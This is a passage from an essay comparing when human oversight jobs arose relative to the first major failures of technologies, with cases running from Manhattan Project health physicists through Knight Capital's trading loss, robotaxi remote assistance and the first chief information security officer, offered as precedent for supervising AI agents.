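The biggest difference was probably that in 1979 a regulator already had the power to license nuclear plants. Congress spent years debating whether it could regulate boilers, and then had to create an inspection service. The nuclear commission already required plants to show that their staff were qualified before it would license them. Only three of the task force's 23 proposals required a change in the regulations. The advisor was not one of them, so a letter was enough to require plants to have one.

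The same power made the job easy to undo. Less than six years after the first advisors started work, the commission needed only a policy statement to let plants drop the separate position. By contrast, an Act of Congress established the steamboat inspectors' jobs, and their service became the basis of the Coast Guard's current marine safety work.

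## Jobs created before disasters: radiation, gene research and air traffic

The jobs of steamboat inspector and nuclear shift advisor were created after explosions and a reactor accident. Health physicists, who protect people from radiation, were already at work in 1942, before the world's first reactor ran. Biosafety officers in gene research also started before a disaster, as did air traffic controllers, although the controllers' case is less clear.

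### What people already knew about radiation

In 1899, less than four years after X-rays were discovered, the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of the harm they caused. Kathren and Tarr (1974) add in *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* that many people continued to believe X-rays were harmless.

Injuries from radium were a clearer warning. Women who painted watch dials with radium paint shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed some of the paint. Many developed decaying jawbones and, later, bone cancer. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) explains that the early safety limits had covered only radiation that reached the body from outside.

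In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a daily exposure limit for workers of 0.1 roentgen (a unit of exposure to X-rays and similar rays). Radiologists already had standing committees on radiation protection, but hardly anyone spent even half their working time on it.

### Eight people in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago built the first reactor for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project. Its director, Arthur Compton, recalled that his physicists became worried because few of the early experimenters with radioactive materials had lived long, and they would be handling materials millions of times more active. "What was their own life expectancy?" he wrote, in a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014). Compton set up a health division in 1942 under a radiologist, Robert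 Stone.

Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had studied cosmic rays with Compton, led the division's Health Physics Section. He was the first person to use the title "health physicist", and his group were the first to work on radiation safety full-time, according to *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project* (Frame, 1996). They had the odd name partly for secrecy and partly because most of them were physicists.

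Kathren and Tarr count eight members, including Wollan. The first post dates from 1942, but the group filled gradually. Karl Morgan, one of the eight, joined only in 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*.

Wollan's first task was to calculate how much shielding the reactor needed. When it started up on December 2, 1942, in a squash court under a sports stadium, he had an instrument on the balcony to measure the radiation. He apparently spent part of the day walking the streets with another instrument to check his calculations.

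### Measuring a dose

The laboratory's instruments were designed for cancer treatment, which uses large doses of radiation. Carl Gamertsfelder, whom Wollan hired that autumn, remembered a meter that measured roentgens per minute, when the group needed to measure thousandths of a roentgen per hour. At one roentgen per minute, a worker would reach the daily limit in six seconds.

Even a suitable instrument could give misleading readings. The Department of Energy's *Oral History of Health Physicist Carl C. Gamertsfelder, Ph.D* (1995) describes a radiation detector whose readings started going backwards during a long run of the reactor. The detector contained a bit of radioactive material to cancel out the natural radioactivity of its brass, and the material turned out to be uranium, which was also the reactor's fuel.

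The group measured each worker's daily exposure with pocket ionization chambers, which were about the size of a pen. A knock or damp air could make a chamber read too high, so each worker carried two, and the health physicists took the lower reading as the day's dose.

Wollan also improved the film badge. Photographic film darkens when radiation hits it, and hospitals had used this effect for years, sometimes crudely. In one test, exposure was acceptable if you could read a newspaper through the developed film. But the same dose could darken the film by different amounts, depending on the energy of the rays. Wollan's group covered packets of dental film with a millimetre of cadmium to reduce this error, and began issuing standard badges in late 1943.

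None of these devices could detect radioactive material that a worker had breathed in or swallowed, the way radium had entered the dial painters' bodies and harmed them. In 1945 the project began testing the urine of workers who might have taken in plutonium, but routine checks for swallowed or inhaled material came only after the war, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025).

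### What a health physicist could stop

In 1944 Herbert Parker, another of the eight, moved to Hanford in Washington State, where the project was building large reactors to make plutonium. He introduced the Special Work Permit, which the National Park Service's *B Reactor Health Physics Exhibit* describes as a standard list of instructions for a job in a radioactive area. A health physicist wrote the permit, which told workers what to wear, how long they could stay and when to take breaks. A fitter repairing a pipe where the radiation measured 0.5 roentgen an hour would reach the daily limit in 12 minutes, so a longer repair would need several fitters or better shielding.

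The permit was a form of approval, and the badges and urine tests were forms of review. Health physicists also monitored some work as it happened. Morgan, who ran health physics at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled that workers would not dig a trench or climb down a ladder in a suspect area unless one of his surveyors was there with an instrument. He was speaking about his own staff some fifty years later, and he described trust, not a formal power to stop work. But if workers refused to start without a surveyor, their trust may have been as effective as a formal rule.

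Health physicists had less influence over decisions about the project as a whole. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, became frustrated with the Chicago scientists because their concern about radiation threatened to slow work on the bomb. In spring 1943 he created a separate medical section that answered to him and could overrule Stone's division. According to the project's official history (Manhattan District, 1946), the section was meant to "supervise and advise", and to help the project progress by protecting its employees' health. Advice that would have delayed the project did not fit this purpose well.

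### Where protection failed

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Stone wrote in 1943 that nobody had ever exposed so many people to so much radiation. There were too few health physicists to keep up. The National Academies found that women often got no dosimeter, and that a zero in the records may mean nobody measured the worker's dose. Wearing a dosimeter did not become standard for all Oak Ridge employees until 1951.

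People outside the sites had even less protection, although Compton had made the public's safety one of the health division's two aims. Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air from 1944 to 1947. In 1990 the energy secretary acknowledged that this could have harmed people living nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The project's medical programme also commissioned experiments in which project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium, without their knowledge, to find out what it did in the body.

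The project's first known deaths from radiation accidents happened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed and assembled the bombs. To find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, they put together slightly less than that amount and surrounded it, piece by piece, with material that reflected escaping neutrons back in. Adding one piece too many would set off a burst of radiation.

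The physicist Robert Wilson once saw colleagues come close to a fatal radiation accident. When somebody switched a radiation counter back on, it lit up at once, and Wilson thought a few more cubes of material could have made the stack lethal. He complained angrily to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave for the bomb test site the next day and let the matter drop. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) quotes his later belief that he might have saved two lives by pursuing the complaint.

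On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was doing such an experiment alone, late at night. His counter showed that the brick in his hand would start a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the pile. He then took the pile apart by hand, which exposed him to more radiation, and died 25 days later, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. The laboratory continued the experiments. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring two half-shells together around the plutonium core Daghlian had used, without letting the shells touch. The shells closed, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos halted the work only after this second accident.

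Daghlian's counter worked and he understood the warning, but monitoring could not save him because the burst was over faster than anyone could react. He needed someone to insist beforehand that nobody work alone, or that the pieces be arranged so that a slip would separate them. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of health and safety at Los Alamos, mainly took regular blood samples from the workers, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*, and these could show harm only after it had happened.

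The lag for health physicists is therefore minus three years, from the first post in 1942 to Daghlian's death in 1945. The dial painters' deaths are counted under the older technology, but they were much of the reason the project took precautions. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the project, later wrote that without the dial painters, the project's managers could reasonably have rejected the precautions.

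Health physics then developed in the usual order. Formal training began at Oak Ridge in 1944, and health physicists at a 1955 conference in Ohio voted 180 to 15 to form a society. A certification board followed.

### Gene research: a pause and then a condition of funding

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people.

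In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such work, but laboratory staff had often caught diseases from the ordinary germs they studied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the paused gene research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These precautions could include physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists were concerned about the public, but also about lawsuits, which lawyers at the meeting warned they could face if somebody became infected.

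The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Each university or institute needed a committee to review its experiments. The rules later also required a biosafety officer wherever scientists did the more dangerous kinds of work. The officer inspects laboratories, advises scientists and reports problems to the committee. Like the clinical safety officer's job, this oversight job can be one person's side task.

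NIH could enforce its guidelines, though they were not law, by withdrawing grants from a whole institution, which gave universities a reason to check their own scientists. It could also punish individuals. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants.

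Companies that received no NIH money did not have to follow the agency's gene research guidelines, though many did so voluntarily. In 1977, Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. That same year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories in the city.

No known outbreak has come from gene splicing. This doesn't prove that biosafety officers prevented one, because the danger may have been much smaller than scientists feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. There is no lag to measure between the guidelines and a first major failure unless gene therapy counts as the same technology. In that case, the first major failure was the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a 1999 trial, more than twenty years after the guidelines.

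### Air traffic: a post in 1935, full authority in 1958

By the mid-1930s, airliners from several companies were converging on the same few American airports, often in cloud. Each airline kept track of its own planes but not its competitors'. In December 1935 a group of airlines opened a joint control centre at Newark, New Jersey. The federal government took over the centre in July 1936, along with newer ones in Chicago and Cleveland.

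The controllers moved markers across a map to follow each flight. They could not talk to the pilots directly, so they telephoned instructions to airline dispatchers and airport towers, which passed them on by radio.

The job of air traffic controller came before the collision that changed American law, but after the first failure. In 1922, a British airliner and a French one collided in poor visibility over northern France, killing all seven people aboard the two planes.

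That collision, between two airliners over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, killed all 128 people aboard. A controller in Salt Lake City had received reports that both planes were flying at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. He had no duty to warn them because they were outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

Congress then provided much more money for radar and controllers. After two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between airliners and military jets, it created the Federal Aviation Agency, with authority over both military and civilian traffic. The airlines had created the job of controller 21 years before the Grand Canyon collision, but controllers got much of their equipment and authority only after it.

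### Which conditions mattered

These jobs began in similar conditions, but some attempts at protection under those conditions created no job. Radiology before 1942 is a useful comparison with health physics because both involved radiation.

| Case | Earlier harm | Were the specialists at risk? | Who paid or operated | Cost to the main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health physics, 1942 | Injuries from X-rays and radium | Yes | One government project | Low for badges, high for anything that delayed the bomb |
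| Gene research, 1976 | Infections caught in laboratories | Yes | One main funder | Months of delay for some experiments, then extra equipment |
| Air traffic, 1935 | Crashes and a few collisions | Pilots were | A few airlines | Some waiting in bad weather |
| Radiology before 1942 (no full-time job) | Burns and cancers | Yes | Many separate clinics | A salary that few clinics could afford |

Radiologists knew radiation was harmful and suffered from it themselves, but more than forty years passed before anyone made protection a full-time job. The job most likely began at the Manhattan Project because it was a single employer with thousands of workers to protect. A clinic with one X-ray machine would have had little for a health physicist to do.

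Who is at risk also matters. The dial painters were in more danger than most radiologists, but their employers denied responsibility and could replace them. Compton's physicists were hard to replace and could take their worries straight to him.

Having few operators also does not ensure that an oversight job is created before a disaster. American nuclear plants had a single regulator, but it required an engineer to advise each shift only after the Three Mile Island accident. An organisation that can easily create a job still needs a reason to do so, and that reason is often earlier harm.

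The burden of oversight seems to have less effect on whether an oversight job exists than on how much authority it carries. In each case, overseers got authority early where using it imposed little burden. Groves accepted film badges but took control of the medical programme when it threatened his schedule. Gene scientists accepted a pause of several months, and companies outside the funding system escaped the rules that followed. Airlines accepted air traffic control in cloud, where a collision would have harmed them far more than a delay, but controllers had little say over planes in clear skies until 1956.

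## Supervising fast or numerous machines: automated trading and driverless cars

Railway comptrollers checked people, and boiler inspectors checked machines that people operated. Trading programs and driverless cars act without an operator, so their supervisors are the closest precedent for people who supervise AI agents. A trading program can lose a fortune before anyone finds the fault. A car is slow enough for a person to follow, but paying someone to watch each car would cancel much of the saving from not having a driver.

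### A rule against unchecked orders

Investors trade on a stock exchange through brokers. By 2010, some brokers let customers' computers send orders straight to the exchange under the brokers' names, bypassing the brokers' checks. Traders called this "naked" access. If a customer's program ordered a million shares instead of a thousand, the exchange could fill the order before the broker knew.

In January 2010 the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed ending the practice. On May 6, while the proposal was pending, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the flash crash. The SEC adopted the rule on November 3. The crash may have made the rule easier to adopt, but it didn't prompt the proposal, which was more than three months old by then. The agency's guide for small firms, *Rule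 15c3-5*, gives the general risks of rapid automated trading as the reason for the rule.

The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Brokers have to describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Brokers had to follow most of the rule from July 2011.

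Nobody can approve thousands of orders a second, so a person sets the limit and software applies it. Like the Securities Act of 1933, the rule required an existing executive to sign, and did not require brokers to create a new post.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On August 1, 2012, when the rule had been in force for a year, one of its programs went wrong. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the failure.

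The program, called SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which a counter stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether it would still stop Power Peg.

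In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code over several days, beginning on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

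Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on August 1, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so if a customer wanted 500 shares, the server bought 500 and then kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information.

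Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their screen did not show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

The technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

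Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician could have prevented the incident. Such a check would have taken little effort, but it would have caught only this kind of mistake. A firm-wide limit that blocked further orders would also have worked against unforeseen faults. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for SMARS.

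Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data for real quotes, and Knight fixed little beyond that problem. The following March the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The certificate should have said that the controls complied, but he did not notice the difference.

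Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was a small fraction of the trading loss, which had already given every other broker a much stronger reason to check its software.

Google's engineers agree in advance on how many errors will stop a launch. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they had to decide during the emergency. Disconnecting SMARS would also have stopped good orders, which may be why they tried to repair it first.

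### Registering designers and staffing the stop button

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, later required the people mainly responsible for designing stock-trading algorithms to register as securities traders, along with those who supervise that work from day to day. They have to pass an examination, as human traders do. The requirement makes sense because a programmer's decision can produce more trades than any human trader could. It would have done little to help Knight, because the immediate problem there was that a technician missed a server.

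European Union rules deal with Knight's problem more directly. A firm that uses trading algorithms must have staff monitor them in real time, including risk-control staff who are separate from the traders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Someone still has to decide to cancel them, and at Knight, five minutes of hesitation would have cost about $50 million. The ability to cancel orders therefore works best alongside automatic limits.

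### One person in every test car

Companies that tested driverless cars put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The safety driver had almost nothing else to do, so this was an oversight job.

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

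On March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it was too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the safety driver instead.

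Uber's software also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The safety driver was looking down towards her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In a test at the site four days later, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance the car, at 45 miles an hour, would have taken almost ten seconds to cover. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the woman or hit her less hard.

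Investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The driver had completed that route 73 times with the software in control. Uber filmed its drivers, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even these rare checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at this driver's recordings.

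A second person in the car would very likely have noticed the television show. Uber had needed people to watch its safety drivers but had done little to ensure that anyone did. When it resumed testing that December, it had gone back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. A new safety department took over training and operational safety from the operations department.

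### When nobody is in the car

Other companies removed the safety driver. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

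California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. At the end of 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxis.

Pulling over is normally safe when a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, and companies rely on it when a car loses contact with their staff. In this crash, it made the injuries worse. A remote employee would have had only seconds to realise that someone was under the car and keep it from moving.

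### Remote staff who wait to be asked

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, answered that its remote specialists can give a lorry information or advice but cannot drive it. The others described similar arrangements, though Tesla's staff can take over a stopped car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

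Waymo's reply describes the process in the most detail. When one of its taxis encounters something ambiguous, the software sends a request to a pool of remote human agents. An agent with the right training might look at the camera images and suggest a path around an obstacle, then return to the pool. This usually takes seconds. The software keeps driving while it waits, often resolves the ambiguity before the agent answers, and can reject the agent's suggestion.

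Waymo stresses that its agents do not watch cars continuously, so their work is not monitoring. At May Mobility, a smaller company, the work is closer to approval, because staff can approve a manoeuvre generated by the car's software. In both cases the software controls when a person is involved, which is a serious weakness because software that is wrong but registers high confidence may not send an alert. Remote agents resemble the nuclear shift advisors, who could offer an opinion but could not insist on it. The agents' main duty is to help the car continue its trip, so most of them do not hold oversight jobs in the strict sense.

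Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although each agent covered fewer in practice because not every car is on the road at once. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an agent was on duty.

The number of robotaxis is growing quickly. The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo alone had about 4,000 by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars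 send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to reveal how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also found no federal standards for remote assistance, so the companies mostly make their own rules. For example, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. California does require training for remote staff. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

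Wrong advice from remote agents is a better-documented danger than delays in the connection, though the senator's report discusses delays with considerable concern. The report describes an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore unsafe advice. The delays average 250 milliseconds for Waymo's agents in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States, but the research the report cites on them concerns people who steer a car remotely, which Waymo's agents do not do.

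### How many machines one person can supervise

A simple formula from research on robot teams gives the largest possible span of supervision, N:

N = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 60 minutes before it needs two minutes of help. While it runs, its supervisor has time to help 30 other robots, so the span is 31. If a robot needs five minutes of help after every ten minutes, the supervisor can help only two others in the meantime, so the span is three.

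The formula can also be used in reverse to test a company's staffing. If a remote agent spends 30 seconds on each request, one agent can cover 43 moving cars only if each car runs for at least 21 minutes between requests.

Better software doesn't always increase the span as much as expected. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by 2026. If those obstacles were easier to handle than other problems, the remaining requests may take longer. If cars run twice as long between requests but each request takes twice as long to handle, the span stays the same.

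The formula also assumes that the machines need help one at a time. The supervisor of 31 robots spends two minutes on each in every 62-minute cycle, which leaves no time to rest or catch up. If two robots need help at once, one has to wait, and the delay carries over to the robots after it. If all 31 stop at once, the last waits an hour. With 15 robots, the supervisor would be busy about half the time and could catch up after some of these delays.

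| Time unattended | Time per intervention | Largest span | Longest wait if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 | 60 minutes |
| 21 minutes | 30 seconds | 43 | 21 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes |

A shared pool of remote agents like Waymo's helps when two cars happen to need help at the same moment, because their requests can go to different people. It helps much less when many cars have the same problem at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, and stationary taxis added to the traffic jams.

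Machines that run the same software are especially likely to fail together. Knight's technicians made a single change that spread a fault from one server to eight. An employer therefore has to hire enough staff for the worst hour, which is expensive, or run fewer machines when staff can't keep up. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. Passengers may then wait longer, but fewer cars will need help at once.

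## Before or after failure: the dates compared

Steamboat boilers killed people for 22 years before the United States had federal inspectors, but health physicists started work three years before the Manhattan Project's first fatal radiation accident. Generalizing from either case alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about oversight jobs. The dating rule makes it possible to compare all the jobs, along with two that came with office computers, the data protection officer and the chief information security officer.

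### A law without a disaster and a bank with a break-in

A data protection officer checks how an organisation uses information about people. West Germany's data protection law of 1977 required one in any company where at least five employees regularly processed personal data by computer. The officer reported directly to the head of the company, who could not tell the officer how to apply the law. Politicians were worried about what governments and companies might do with large databases, and no single leak or theft seems to have prompted the law.

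The European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection officer in most public bodies and in organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. It also forbids employers to dismiss these officers for doing their job, a protection that would be very useful to a clinical safety officer who refused to sign. But data protection officers can only advise, so a company may ignore their advice and take the legal risk.

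A chief information security officer protects an organisation's computers and data from attack. This job did come from a break-in. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, the American bank Citicorp discovered in June 1994 that hackers had got into the system its corporate customers used to transfer money. The hackers moved about $11 million, though the final loss was only $400,000. Citicorp kept quiet, but the theft was about to become public because the FBI wanted to extradite the main suspect from Britain. The board told the chief executive to hire someone to prevent another attack.

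Steve Katz became chief information security officer in early 1995 and recalled that nobody had used the title before, according to ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023). *Backstory of the World's First Chief Information Security Officer*, by the trade journalist Morgan (2020), dates the post to 1994 and quotes Katz recalling that he was offered "a blank check". Both accounts rely on what Katz said decades later. But the title existed by 1997, when Katz used it to introduce himself to a congressional subcommittee (Katz, 1997, *1997 Congressional Hearings*).

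Katz had run a security department at another bank, Morgan Guaranty, since 1984. When a demonstration found viruses on that bank's computers, he asked the board for $400,000 for anti-virus software and got it. The break-in at Citicorp brought him a new title and a staff of about 600, but he had been doing similar work for ten years.

### Eleven jobs in one table

A positive lag means that the failure came first, and a dash means that the lag can't be calculated.

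| Job and technology | First post | Mandate | First major failure | Stated trigger | Lag of post, in years | Lag of mandate, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial controller, large companies | By 1883 | 1933, a signature only | Unknown for railways; 1929 crash used for the mandate | Growth; for the mandate, the crash | – | +4 |
| Site reliability engineer, online services | 2003 | None | Unknown | Growth | – | – |
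| Clinical safety officer, health software | 2004 or 2005 | 2009 | A death between 2005 and 2011 | A safety review | 0 to −7 | +4 to −2 |
| Boiler inspector, steamboats | 1838 | 1838, replaced by a stronger law in 1852 | 1816 | Explosions | +22 | +22 |
| Shift technical advisor, commercial reactors | By January 1980 | October 1979 | March 1979 | Three Mile Island | 0 or +1 | 0 |
| Health physicist, atomic bomb project | 1942 | Unknown | 1945 | Earlier injuries from X-rays and radium | −3 | – |
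| Biosafety officer, gene splicing | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | None known | Scientists' fear of infections | – | – |
| Air traffic controller, airliners | 1935 | 1958, full authority | 1922 | Crowded airports; for the law, collisions | +13 | +36 |
| Automated-trading supervisor, share trading | Unknown | 2010, controls but no new post | May 2010 | Risks of fast trading | – | 0 |
| Data protection officer, computer records | By 1977 | 1977 in West Germany, 2018 across the EU | Unknown | Fear of misuse | – | – |
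| Chief information security officer, bank computers | 1995 | Varies by industry | 1994, if a small loss counts | The Citicorp break-in | +1 | – |

Only six of the eleven jobs have a lag for the first post. The failure came first for boiler inspectors, air traffic controllers, chief information security officers and shift advisors. The lag for shift advisors counts as zero or one year, but the actual gap was up to nine months. The job came first for health physicists and probably for clinical safety officers.

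That majority of four to two is fragile. If Katz's department at Morgan Guaranty counts as the first post, the lag for information security changes from plus one to minus ten, and the split becomes three to three. Citicorp's loss is also a poor example of a major failure, since $400,000 is not a very large sum for a bank, but without it the information security entry would be blank. The lag for air traffic controllers would change to minus 21 if we counted from the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, which led to the 1958 law. But the rule is to count from the first failure, so the 1922 collision over France is the better choice.

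The lag also depends heavily on how broadly we define the technology. In 1961 an accident at a small army reactor in Idaho killed three operators. If we treated army and commercial reactors as one technology, the shift advisor's lag would rise to about 19 years. The accident at Three Mile Island would then look like the latest of several warnings, and the quick response to it would look much less impressive.

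The rule also undercounts foresight, because a job gets a negative lag only once something has gone badly wrong. The biosafety officer gets a blank because gene splicing has had no known major failure. Counting that job and the data protection officer among those that came first would make four that came first and four that came after a failure. If the danger was always small, though, creating the job early was cautious but prevented little.

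### Who pays for the failure

An organisation that would bear the losses from a failure has a good reason to appoint someone to oversee the technology early, while a legislature can overcome objections to a mandate more easily after a disaster. These incentives suggest the hypothesis that the first oversight posts often come before a major failure if the operator would bear the loss, and that mandates and real authority usually come after one.

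The first half of the hypothesis has little support. Health physics is the only clear case for it, because the scientists who ran the experiments were among those in danger. Railway comptrollers and site reliability engineers might also support it, since the railways and Google stood to lose money, but neither job can be compared with a dated failure.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. The owner of Three Mile Island stood to lose a reactor but had no engineer advising each shift. Steamboat owners could lose their boats in an explosion, though passengers suffered far more. Knight Capital was risking its own money but let a technician's work go unchecked. The NHS appointed a clinical safety officer even though patients would bear most of the harm.

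Bearing the loss probably matters only if the operator also expects a loss. Compton's physicists and Hartford's boiler insurers expected one because they knew of earlier deaths. Knight's chief executive, by contrast, had signed a certificate about the firm's trading controls less than five months before they failed.

The dates give more support to the second half of the claim, that mandates follow failures. Of the six mandates with lags, five came after the failure, including the two with lags listed as zero. Nuclear plants received their orders seven months after Three Mile Island, and the SEC adopted its trading rule six months after the flash crash. The SEC case is weaker evidence because the agency had proposed the rule before the crash. The sixth mandate, the NHS standards, could have come before or after the first death. West Germany's law and the gene research rules are the clearest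 exceptions, because neither followed a known disaster.

But part of this pattern would appear even if nobody ever learned from a failure. A law that requires a new job also creates it, so a mandate can hardly come long before the first post, though it can come decades later. The later the date, the more time there has been for something to go wrong. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance each year of its first major failure, as long as it has not yet had one. The chance that no failure has happened after n years is then:

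chance of no failure = 0.95ⁿ

A post created after ten years would come before the first failure 60 per cent of the time, and a mandate after thirty years would do so only 21 per cent of the time. Railway companies had comptrollers for at least fifty years before the Securities Act, and it would have been surprising if no financial disaster had happened in between.

The reasons people gave are therefore better evidence than the dates. Congress acted on steamboats after the *Moselle* exploded and paid for more radar after the Grand Canyon collision. Katz got money from one board without a break-in, but the bank that gave him an unlimited budget had just had one. Failures seem to matter more for expanding an overseer's budget and authority than for creating the job.

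### Why many disasters create no job

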